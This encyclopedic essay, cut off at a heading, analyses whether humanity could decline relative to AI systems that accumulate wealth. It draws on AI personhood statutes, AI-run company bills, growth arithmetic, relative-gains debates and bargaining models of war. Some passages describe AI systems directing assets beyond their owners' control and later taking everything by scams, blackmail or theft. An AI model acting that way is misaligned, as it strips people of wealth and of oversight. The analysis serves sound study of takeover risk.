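# Human Relative Decline if AI Systems Become Collectively Richer than People

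## What it would mean for AI systems to be richer than people

Relative decline is a fall in one party's share of total wealth or power. It can happen alongside an absolute gain, meaning that the party has more than it had before. In the decades before 1914, for example, Britain grew richer while its share of the world's industry shrank, because Germany and the United States were growing faster. Political scientists have studied such shifts mainly between states, and mainly because some ended in war.

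Newer work in economics, law and philosophy raises the possibility that humanity as a whole will decline relative to AI systems. If AI systems did most of the world's work and kept the proceeds, they could in time hold more wealth than all people together. People might still live far better than they do now, but their share of wealth would have fallen, and perhaps with it their ability to decide what happens next.

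AI-held wealth means assets that AI systems control for their own ends. A program that trades shares for a pension fund has no wealth in this sense, even if it picks every purchase, because the gains go to the pensioners and the trustees can switch it off. It would have wealth if it could direct the money towards a goal the trustees never chose and they could not in practice stop it.

"Ends of their own" need not imply consciousness. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) counts a system as goal-driven if it selects actions because they promote some goal, whether its developers designed it that way or the tendency emerged in training. Some philosophers object that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", which they think requires a body and a social world. Bales grants that current systems may fail that test, but doubts that the objection rules out goals in future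 ones. Bales's weaker definition is enough for the question of who commands resources, because people who lose wealth to an AI system lose just as much whether or not the system cares about anything.

### Who owns what AI earns

Much economic writing on AI and wealth is about property owned by people. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* starts from the fact that machines have so far needed workers: a third hammer adds little when there are only two hands. This has kept capital's share of national income in developed countries between about 20 and 40 percent, with the rest going to labour. Once robots and computers can do every job, adding more machines stays useful, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100 percent. AI would then produce nearly everything, but people would own the machines, and if ownership were broad, ordinary households would live on dividends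 instead of wages.

Ownership is already concentrated, and Trammell expects it to become more so. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Trammell estimates that after full automation the income figure might settle around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Because the rich actually save more and earn better returns, without heavy taxes on capital nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs.

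Such a world would be grossly unequal, and Trammell notes that concentrated capital brings political and military power. But people would still own all the capital, and even the entrepreneurs would be, in Trammell's phrase, "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Humanity's share of total wealth would fall only if AI systems controlled assets for their own ends.

In practice, it may be hard to tell whether wealth belongs to people or to AI systems. Suppose an AI adviser manages a family's holdings through thousands of companies that no family member can keep track of. The family legally owns everything, but a reasonable test of whether the wealth is still theirs is whether they could take the money back if they noticed something they disliked.

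### What the law says, and what it leaves open

AI systems currently own nothing. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) explains that they are the property of the companies that create them and have neither rights nor duties. It proposes giving advanced systems private-law rights (the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes American law the same way, but adds that courts and legislatures have not yet settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else.

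Several American states have gone further and written the exclusion into statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The early bills had little to do with AI. Idaho's also denied personhood to animals and environmental entities, and according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), a later proposal in Washington State listed AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather. Tennessee's law, which became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, is narrower and more direct. According to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), it excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person".

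More states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced one in September that would also stop defendants from using AI as a defense against criminal liability. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. It is one of a newer group of bills, including ones in Missouri and Wisconsin, that explicitly say AI may not own property or hold corporate office. None of the enacted laws has an expiry date, but the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's in court.

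These statutes change little for now because AI systems already had no rights. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons later. They do not address whether an AI system may run a corporation, which is already a legal person and can own property.

Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering a new kind of company whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that this "artificial intelligence company" could hold and sell property, take on obligations and go to court. Nay, who runs the firm leading the project, argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company without a human in charge. As recently as January 2026, however, Government Technology reported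 that Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, thought an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company because of the "human touches" involved.

Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), these companies could exist only inside a supervised trial lasting 30 months. Each would have a single member, itself a Delaware entity, which must keep the company adequately capitalised and swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, object that the scheme would still give an AI agent the rights of a corporation in practice, and they see machine-only corporations as a step towards human disempowerment. As the bill is drafted, the companies' assets would not amount to AI-held wealth as long as the member could actually terminate the agent, which the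 oath does not guarantee.

Argentina's government has proposed a looser arrangement in a bill sent to Congress in May 2026. It would create a "non-human corporation" that can hold assets and sign contracts, with or without human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) found that the draft still requires people in three roles: a legal representative for acts that need a signature, a promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. All three answer for the company without having to own any of it. If the company has no shareholders, no human ultimately owns its profits, so the proposal comes closer to AI-held wealth than Delaware's does. A Senate committee took the bill up again in August, as Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026). It had not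 become law by September, when Pessarini collected experts' criticisms of it in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026).

An AI agent can also gain control of wealth without a new kind of company. A person can authorize an agent to spend from an account while still owning the account and being able to cancel the authorization. That protection weakens if the owner stops checking, or if the agent moves the money somewhere the owner cannot reach. Digital currency makes such a move easier, because anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and no bank has to accept the holder as a customer. The trade site Claw Times reports that a firm named ClawBank has an agent, Manfred, to which a limited liability company "belongs". It says Manfred can already transact in more than 30 cryptocurrencies, and that fully autonomous trading is due to launch by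 the end of May 2026. This is promotional material, and ownership by software is hard to reconcile with the law as Salib and Goldstein describe it, so the claim is more plausible if it means that Manfred controls the company rather than owns it.

So even if AI systems are banned from owning assets, they may still direct them. AI Frontiers concedes that although legal rights might help a rogue system gather wealth, a sufficiently powerful one might do so without them.

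### Wealth and other kinds of power

Wealth differs from income, military strength and political authority. Wealth is a stock of assets, and income is what comes in over a year. AI systems could earn most of the world's income but hold none of its wealth if their owners took the earnings. Military strength is the ability to win by force, and turning money into it takes time, suppliers and somewhere to put the weapons. In 1990 Kuwait was much richer per head than Iraq, but Iraq's army overran it in about two days. Political authority is the recognised right to make rules that others must obey. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose much of their influence over states and economies without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces human labour and thought and so weakens controls such as voting and consumer choice. If they are right, people could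 gradually lose political authority even while keeping legal title to everything.

A dispute over the Argentine bill concerned the same distinction. President Javier Milei had likened the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. Milei answered in *Comunicado Oficial N°149* that the Dutch state had given the company sovereign powers to administer territory, use military force and conclude treaties. A state could dissolve an AI-run company or seize its assets. That is a fair account of the legal difference, but it assumes that the state remains the stronger party. This assumption is safe for one company in Buenos Aires and much less so if AI systems collectively held half the world's wealth.

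Bales makes the issue more precise by distinguishing two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and money is an example. When one party has illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients gain capacities too.

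The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is about power-to. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire them. Bales argues that to conclude that people would lose power, one needs a further claim about how AI systems acquire their resources or what they do with them. They might steal resources or exhaust those that are easy to get. They might also use honestly earned wealth to dominate people, wreck the conditions for a decent daily life ("incapacitation"), or take over the decisions that shape civilisation ("disenfranchisement"). Bales thinks the most radical of these outcomes would require extremely strong AI systems, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

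A rise in AI-held wealth increases AI systems' power-to, or ability to get things done, and automatically lowers people's share of total wealth. Wealth figures alone don't show whether it also reduces what people can do or puts them under someone else's control. They also don't show that AI systems would act together, just as a total for human wealth doesn't imply that it has a single owner.

### A worked example

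Suppose people hold 100 units of wealth, growing 3 percent a year, and AI systems hold 1 unit, growing 30 percent. These rates are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Year | People | AI systems | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 134 | 14 | 91% |
| 15 | 156 | 51 | 75% |
| 20 | 181 | 190 | 49% |
| 25 | 209 | 706 | 23% |
| 30 | 243 | 2,620 | 8.5% |

After 30 years in this example, people are 2.4 times richer than when they started but hold less than 9 percent of total wealth, even though nobody has taken anything from them. The example assumes that people keep what they own, and whether they would is a separate question.

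Each year the ratio of AI holdings to human holdings rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. People's share after *t* years is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01 × 1.26^*t*). It falls slowly at first, by 8 points in the first decade, and then quickly, by 52 points between years 15 and 25. The starting amount matters less than the gap in growth rates. If AI systems began with a hundredth of a unit, they would overtake people after about 40 years instead of 20. With the original starting amount but 10 percent annual growth instead of 30, they would take about 70 years.

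That gap is also the assumption most open to challenge. If AI systems can earn 30 percent, people who bought shares in the same machines should earn close to that, and if they reinvested all of it, their share of wealth would hardly fall. For the decline to happen, people must be unable to make those investments, or must spend much of the return on living. Trammell's account of inequality among people gives some reason to expect both. The best investments are often open only to large private investors, and the wealth gap between savers and spenders widens once nearly all income comes from capital. An AI system with no living expenses could reinvest almost everything it earns.

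In this kind of decline, people would be richer than any earlier generation but would own a minority of the world's assets. Would this make violent conflict between people and AI systems more likely? Could the two sides manage the decline peacefully, on terms people would have reason to accept?

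## Whether a smaller share matters if everyone gains

People who have become twice as rich may not mind that someone else has become twenty times as rich. In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations debated whether states can safely take that attitude.

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states considering a deal have to ask "Who will gain more?" and not just whether both will gain. Realists start from the fact that no authority above states protects them or enforces their promises, a condition realists call anarchy. If the gains split two to one, the state with the larger share could use it to damage or destroy the other. Fear of that can prevent a deal that would have made both states much richer.

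Liberal institutionalists, the best known of whom was Robert Keohane, were more concerned with cheating. They often reasoned from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 10 and the defector loses nothing. Over three rounds, each player loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect. Players who expect to keep meeting therefore have a reason to cooperate, and treaties and international organisations can help by exposing cheats.

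Joseph Grieco answered for the realists. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that a state may refuse a profitable deal even if it is sure that nobody will cheat, because its partner would profit more. The article expresses this in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Suppose a deal gives the state 10 and its partner 30. If k is 0.1, the state values the deal at 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 and accepts. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth nothing to it. If k is 1, the deal is worth −10, and the state refuses although it would have gained 10. The state accepts as long as its partner's gain is less than (1 + k)/k times its own. That limit is 11 times its own gain when k is 0.1 and twice its own gain when k is 1.

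Grieco argues that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, is always above zero, even between allies, because a friend today may be an enemy later. It is higher between old adversaries, on questions of security, and for a state whose relative power has been falling. So the declining party is especially likely to turn down a deal that would make it richer.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's statement of the theory. If a state gets 25, its partner gets 60 and k is 0.7, U is positive (25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5), so the state should accept. Yet Grieco had written that a state would hold back whenever its partner gained relatively more. Lieshout also criticized Grieco for ignoring what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself, because the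 alternative is worse.

The formula has a further problem when one side starts very small. In the earlier example, people start with 100 units of wealth and AI systems with 1, but AI holdings grow much faster. In the first year people gain 3 units and AI systems gain 0.3, so the formula counts the gap in people's favour. People's share falls from the start, but AI systems do not gain more units in a year than people until about year 10. Mosher (2003) argues that states care about percentage gains. Measured that way, the decline would show in the first year, when AI holdings grow ten times as fast as human ones.

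Over the full 30 years, people gain 143 units and AI systems gain about 2,619. With any k above roughly 0.06, the overall result counts as a loss for people. Whether they should see it as a loss depends on Lieshout's question about the alternative. If people would have grown just as rich with AI systems owning nothing, they gained nothing by accepting the large gap. But they are 143 units richer because of this development if human wealth would otherwise have stood still.

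### More parties and cheaper wars

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal granted that states might care about relative gains and asked how much cooperation this would prevent. If there are only two states and they care about nothing else, they will not cooperate at all, since one can get ahead only if the other falls behind. With more states, they have a reason to cooperate, because two states that make a deal both gain relative to the states that stay out, and a state that refuses falls behind those that accept.

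Suppose, as a simplification, that each state values a deal at its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states. A deal that gives it V and its partner W is then worth V − W/(n − 1), where n is the number of states. With two states, a state refuses any deal that gives its partner more than itself. With three, it accepts deals that give its partner up to twice as much, and with eleven, up to ten times as much.

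Grieco objected in 1993 that Snidal's result depended on his assumptions, and Snidal answered with a further proof. New states now usually appear because an old one breaks up, and Mosher later argued that if states also count their gains in percentages, having more of them need not weaken concern about relative gains. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations* describes Snidal's result as applying to two actors who cooperate while other states remain outside. If all people formed one bloc and all AI systems another, there would be no outsiders, and relative gains would matter as much as they could.

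People are not one bloc, and rivalry among them can push all of them into a smaller share. Suppose there are ten countries and a group of AI systems that acts as one. Each country can make a deal that brings it 10 and the AI systems 90. A country that judges deals in the way just described will accept regardless of what the others do, because 10 is more than 90/10. If all ten accept, the countries gain 100 between them and the AI systems gain 900. By the countries' own measure, each is then 89 points worse off than if all had refused. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is familiar from any industry in which firms adopt a technology because their competitors have.

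Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) instead describes states that care only about their own economic welfare and can either trade with or attack one another. When fighting would do them little enough economic harm, cooperation collapses, because each state has to consider what its partner could do with a larger gain. Cooperation becomes possible again when fighting would do more harm, even though the states' goals haven't changed.

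In another example with invented numbers, states A and B each have wealth of 100, and a deal would raise A's to 110 and B's to 130. If they went to war, the winner would take whatever wealth the war left intact. Each side's chance of winning is assumed to be proportional to the square of its wealth, so after the deal B would win with a probability of 130²/(130² + 110²), or 58 percent.

| Share of wealth that war destroys | B's expected result from attacking | What B does | What A ends up with if it accepts the deal |
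|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 112 | Keeps its 130 | 110 |
| 5% | 133 | Attacks | 95, on average |

Without the deal both sides stay at 100, since neither would gain by attacking an equal. So A accepts the deal only if war would be destructive enough. If A began refusing, an observer might conclude that it had become envious of B, even though only the destructiveness of war had changed. The example leaves out bargaining. A could give B about 3 units to keep the peace and still be better off, provided that B did not demand more later.

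This is why *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* treats the whole debate as a confusion of effects with causes. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on how secure it is. The essay adds that the game changes if one player can destroy the other, since three rounds of cooperation are worth having only if both players survive the first.

Keohane came to a similar view. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) wrote that the importance of relative gains varies greatly with the number of major actors and with whether military technology favours attack or defence. They noted that even the realist John Mearsheimer accepted an exception where the threat of aggressive war is low, for example because both sides have nuclear forces that would survive a first strike. They also thought institutions could ease the fear of unequal gains.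 For example, members of an alliance might disclose their military spending so that each could check that no one was pulling ahead. But they conceded that institutions would not help two states whose interests conflict perfectly.

Grieco answered that a state cannot count on present conditions to last. It does not know what its partner will want in twenty years, or whether war will still be expensive then. For this reason, Grieco had argued in the 1988 article that a state unsure who will gain more should prefer an agreement it can leave, whereas institutionalists liked durable agreements because repeated dealings discourage cheating. Grieco's advice is sensible for people dealing with AI systems, but hard to follow. Leaving gets more difficult as the other side's share grows, and may no longer be possible by the time the gap is alarming.

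I think Powell's argument has held up best, because it explains both why Britain does not worry much about American growth and why Waltz's fear is sometimes justified.

### How people choose between more and a larger share

These models treat a state as a single rational decision-maker. Ordinary people also seem to care about relative gains, sometimes even when no one is threatening them.

In 1990, when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States, Robert Reich, later the US labour secretary, put a version of Waltz's question to several groups of Americans. He asked them to choose between a future in which the American economy grew by 25 percent over a decade and the Japanese by 75 percent, and one in which both grew much more slowly but Japan gained little ground. Reich reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that most people in every group except the economists preferred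 slower growth. The polls were informal and don't show whether people disliked the smaller share itself or feared what Japan would do with the larger one.

Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim ran a more careful test in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017). Their survey experiment described a trade policy to Americans and varied who would gain or lose from it in the United States and in the partner country. Respondents put American gains ahead of the total gain, and some even preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. This preference was associated with seeing trade as a competition between nations.

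The same thing happens among people who are not rivals. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the world where they earned $50,000. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays, and most preferred more weeks off even if everyone else got more still.

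People reject unequal splits even when it costs them real money, not only in hypothetical questions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Responders typically reject offers below a fifth of the sum about half the time. Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had 19 people respond to splits of $10 and found that they rejected unfair offers from a person more often than the same offers from a computer. So people might resent an unequal split less when the other party is a machine. However, the computer in that experiment had no use for the money, and people might feel differently about one that kept and spent its winnings.

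### Living well on 1 percent of world income

The philosopher Leonard Dung has argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, for example by causing its extinction. When Leong (2024) shared Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* on a discussion forum, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, replied that "disempowerment" could mean two very different things. In one case, people receive less than 1 percent of world income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In the other, AI systems keep people poor and oppressed for good. Barnett considers the first case acceptable and more or less the default, and the second much worse and less likely. He objected that someone could show that some outcome in this wide range will happen and then make it sound as alarming as the worst one.

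If people received 1 percent of world income, the world economy would have to be a hundred times its present size for them to be no poorer than today. Growing that much would take about 18 years at 30 percent a year. People's share of income can also fall to 1 percent well before their share of wealth does. In the example with growth rates of 3 and 30 percent, if each year's growth counts as income, people's share of income drops below 1 percent around year 30, when they still hold 8.5 percent of all wealth.

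In both of Barnett's cases, people decline in relative terms, possibly by the same amount. They end up better off in absolute terms in the prosperous case, but worse off and under someone else's control in the oppressive one.

Dung replied under Leong's post that the paper referred to something close to the oppressive case, mainly permanent oppression or extinction. Dung thought both outcomes were significant, with important ethical differences between them. The ambiguity affects only one premise of the argument, that AI systems with the wrong goals will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for many goals. Someone who expects AI systems to compromise with people should think the prosperous case much more likely than the oppressive one. Barnett expects compromise, arguing that war usually costs more than trade, even between parties who care nothing for each other.

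Suppose Barnett is right and people are living well on their 1 percent. They would still have an obvious reason to care about the other 99 percent, which is security. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked in the same exchange how people who agreed to peace would know that AI systems would not take everything later, when the systems were even stronger. Dai expects the systems would do so, either gradually, through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft, or all at once. By then people would be consuming much more than they produced, and Dai points out that societies have often killed or dispossessed such classes, as happened to landlords after communist takeovers. Pensioners also live largely on the work of others and are mostly safe, but they can vote, and most of the people supporting them hope to be pensioners one day.

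In Powell's worry about security, people's share of wealth matters only as a means of protection. If something other than wealth reliably protected people, security would give them no reason to prefer a 50 percent share to a 1 percent share.

Some goods are valuable partly because other people have less of them, and Solnick and Hemenway's respondents apparently regarded income as one. Growth cannot give everyone an above-average income. Yet people mostly compare themselves with neighbours, colleagues and relatives, so a relative's new house may bother them more than the wealth of AI systems. AI wealth would be harder to ignore if AI systems wanted the same scarce things as people, such as land and energy, and bid up their prices. When the quantity of something is fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives the example of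 the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed the existing line along their disputed border. India settled for less territory than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed.

People with a small share of wealth could also lose their political voice, even in a democracy where rich and poor have equal votes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed citizens' work and taxes, and that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent them. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has stayed democratic while earning enormous sums from oil. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

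Finally, people could be safe, comfortable and politically equal and still object that nearly all the world's resources were going to ends they had not chosen. How serious this objection is depends on the ends. Who owned the wealth would hardly matter if AI systems used it for much the same things that people would have wanted. But even very rich people might reasonably feel that they had lost control of the future if AI systems converted half the planet into something no person could see the point of.

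Barnett doubts that people had so much control to lose. He argues that civilisation has never had much central control over its values, and that cultural change would carry them far from today's even if every AI system did as it was told. He also argues that delaying AI to gain slightly more influence over this process would deprive people now alive of longer lives, among other things. Dai was surprised that Barnett used the word "slightly" without giving reasons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the counterargument that groups in power may in future be immortal and that digital minds will be possible, so rulers could hold on to their values for much longer than any dynasty has. Barnett thinks some forms of lock-in are likely but the more radical versions are not.

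### Whether peaceful decline would be a bad thing

Barnett goes further and argues that humanity's gradual, peaceful loss of relative power could be good from an impartial point of view. Economic growth has often reduced the standing of a particular group. The Industrial Revolution cost the aristocracy much of its influence, and few people now regret it. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and almost everyone else eventually lived better. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, Barnett argues, their gains should count too. On this view, the important distinction is between beings that can feel and beings that cannot, which may not match the distinction between people and machines. Parents want their children to grow up and pursue their own goals, and Barnett thinks people could take the same attitude to AI systems that behave peacefully and lawfully.

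The argument shows that relative decline is not bad by definition. Anyone who objected to every loss of share would have had to side with the dukes. But the argument relies heavily on the claim that AI systems can enjoy what people give up. An AI system can accumulate wealth to pursue its own goals without feeling anything, and that wealth then benefits nobody. By Barnett's own standard, an impartial observer should regret every unit of wealth that goes to such a system when it could have gone to a person. Nobody yet knows how to tell which AI systems, if any, have experiences, so it would be rash to hand over most of the world's wealth on the assumption that they do.

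The comparison with the aristocracy may also understate the risk from AI. Aristocrats lost ground to people who could marry into their families and who needed the same food, air and climate, so the aristocrats could count on the world remaining habitable for humans. Parents accept that their children will replace them partly because they raised them and see something of themselves in them. AI systems trained on human writing may turn out to resemble us as children resemble their parents, as Barnett suggests, but this is not guaranteed.

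Some critics would reject the impartial standpoint altogether. Most people think it permissible to care more about their own family than about strangers, and many would say the same about favoring humanity. They can want human beings to keep a substantial say in what happens on Earth without believing that AI systems are worthless. This preference seems reasonable to me, although it becomes less attractive if the AI systems can suffer and people keep their share by force.

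Barnett's case applies only to a decline that stays peaceful. People would have to decide whether to accept that decline while they were still strong enough to refuse, and before they could know how AI systems would treat them afterwards.

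## Why an expected loss of power can lead to war

A declining party has a reason to fight early, because its chance of winning will never be better. Many writers have thought this enough to explain preventive war, in which the declining party attacks to stop or prevent a power shift. But war kills people and destroys wealth, leaving the two sides less to divide. If they can roughly foresee how the fighting would end, they could agree on that outcome beforehand and share what the war would have destroyed. The political scientist James Fearon argued that any explanation of war has to show why they fail to reach such an agreement.

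*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two people splitting $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that leaves each of them at least $31. Fearon therefore regarded several familiar explanations of war as incomplete, because they don't explain why the two sides pass up a split that both would prefer. Two of these explanations are that no world government stops states from fighting and that a leader may expect to gain more from a war than it costs.

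### The bargaining model

The same reasoning applies to any dispute over resources. Suppose the resources are worth 1, the rising party has a probability p of winning a war, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the resources. The winner takes what is left, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the rising party and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the declining party. These add up to 1 − d, while a peaceful settlement leaves the whole 1 to share.

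Suppose the rising party has a probability p = 0.3 of winning a war that would destroy a fraction d = 0.2 of the resources. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the rising party and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the declining one. The rising party will accept any share above 0.24, and the declining party will concede up to 0.44, so the bargaining range lies between these limits. In general, the range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Its width is d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

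If the rising party's chance of winning later increases to 60 percent, the range moves up to between 0.48 and 0.68. A rising party that holds 0.3 was content before and is now ready to fight for more. But the declining party would do better by handing over another 0.18 than by fighting, because it would keep 0.52 instead of an expected 0.32. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014) shows that the two sides can never both prefer war to the existing division, so one of them always has something to concede. Even a party that is certain to lose has some bargaining power. If p is 1 and d is 0.2, the stronger side would accept 0.8 to avoid the war, and the weaker side might keep the remaining 0.2.

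So a power shift that has already happened should change who owns what without fighting. The danger of war comes from a future shift that both sides expect.

The model is crude, because real wars often end in partial settlements and the leaders who order a war may not suffer its losses. Fearon excluded such leaders to find out whether war could happen even if each side as a whole acted sensibly.

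### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

One of Fearon's explanations is private information. Each side knows things the other doesn't about its own army and willingness to fight, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If both people in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each will hold out for at least $80, and no split can satisfy them. They can't fix this by talking, because a bluffer would say the same things as someone telling the truth. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it meant to fight.

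Private information may explain less than it seems to. *War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that using them to explain a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) adds that some wars begin after the uncertainty has shrunk. If Britain and Germany had fought in 1939 only because Britain misjudged Hitler's demands, Britain should have satisfied him once it understood them. Instead, the British government became less willing to do so as it learned more.

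Fearon's second explanation for war is that some things, such as a throne, cannot be divided. He doubted that this mattered much in practice, because the side that gives way can receive money or a concession on something else, or the parties can draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisible goods are not a separate cause of war at all. War is itself a lottery for the throne, and a very destructive one. With the numbers used above, fighting is worth 0.24 to one side and 0.56 to the other, while a peaceful draw with the same odds is worth 0.3 and 0.7, so both should prefer the draw. But whoever loses the draw still has an army and may refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

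A dispute over a seemingly indivisible good is therefore a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it. Commitment problems are also Fearon's remaining explanation for war, and the one that matters most for a party in decline.

### How large a power shift has to be

Suppose now that the two sides divide resources worth 1 every year instead of only once. The winner of a war would take everything in all later years except the fraction d that the war destroys. Let β be the value the two sides put on a unit of resources next year compared with one this year. The whole stream is then worth V = 1/(1 − β), or 20 if β is 0.95.

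Powell compares what each side can get by force with what the other can credibly offer. F is what the rising party can expect from fighting this year, F′ is what it can expect from fighting next year, after it has grown stronger, and G is what the declining party can expect from fighting this year.

To keep the peace, the rising party has to offer the declining party at least G. This year it can give up everything, which is worth 1. From next year on it could get F′ by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less than that. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 + β(V − F′). Because 1 + βV is just V, the offer simplifies to V − βF′, and the declining party attacks if G is larger. Subtracting F from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's condition:

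βF′ − F > V − (F + G)

Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over a single period, here a year, is larger than the surplus that peace saves. The shift is how much more the rising party could get by fighting if it waited a year. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could get by fighting. Powell shows that the same condition explains some coups and civil wars, where a group that holds power temporarily uses it before losing it.

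The simplest case is a single jump, in which the rising party's chance of victory goes from p to p + D and then stays there. The surplus is dV, because peace saves exactly what war would destroy. Filling in the other terms and dividing by V turns the condition into (β(p + D) − p)(1 − d) > d. If the parties are very patient, β is close to 1 and this becomes:

D(1 − d) > d

War follows, in other words, if the jump is larger than d/(1 − d).

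If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the jump in the rising party's chance of winning has to exceed 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the declining party to attack. If that chance is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.6, the declining party can expect 0.56 of each year's resources by fighting now. If it waits, the rising party will be able to insist on at least 0.48, leaving it at most 0.52. The declining party will therefore attack, even if the rising party offers it everything for the first year, provided that it values next year's resources at about 92 percent or more of this year's. A less patient party would accept the offer and the smaller share in later years.

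If war would destroy only 2 percent of what is at stake, a jump of just over 2 percentage points in the rising party's chance of winning is enough to lead to war. The declining party can expect 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686 a year from fighting now. If the rising party's chance is about to go from 30 to 33 percent, waiting would leave the declining party with at most 0.677 a year.

| Fraction that war destroys (d) | Jump in p that must be exceeded |
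|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 (impossible) |

If war would destroy half or more of everything, no jump in power is large enough to cause one by this route. The risk of war is greater when war would destroy little, as in Powell's earlier work on relative gains.

Smaller jumps can also lead to war. The thresholds are based on the declining party getting the whole surplus after the shift, but a stronger rival has little reason to concede that much. For example, a jump from 0.3 to 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.25 when d is 0.2. The declining party could end up with as much as 0.6 a year, more than the 0.56 it can expect from fighting now. But if the rising party drives the hardest bargain it can, the declining party gets only 0.4, and if it is patient and foresees this, it will attack. Powell notes that a party with more bargaining power has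 a larger cushion against adverse shifts.

### Why the rising party cannot simply promise to share

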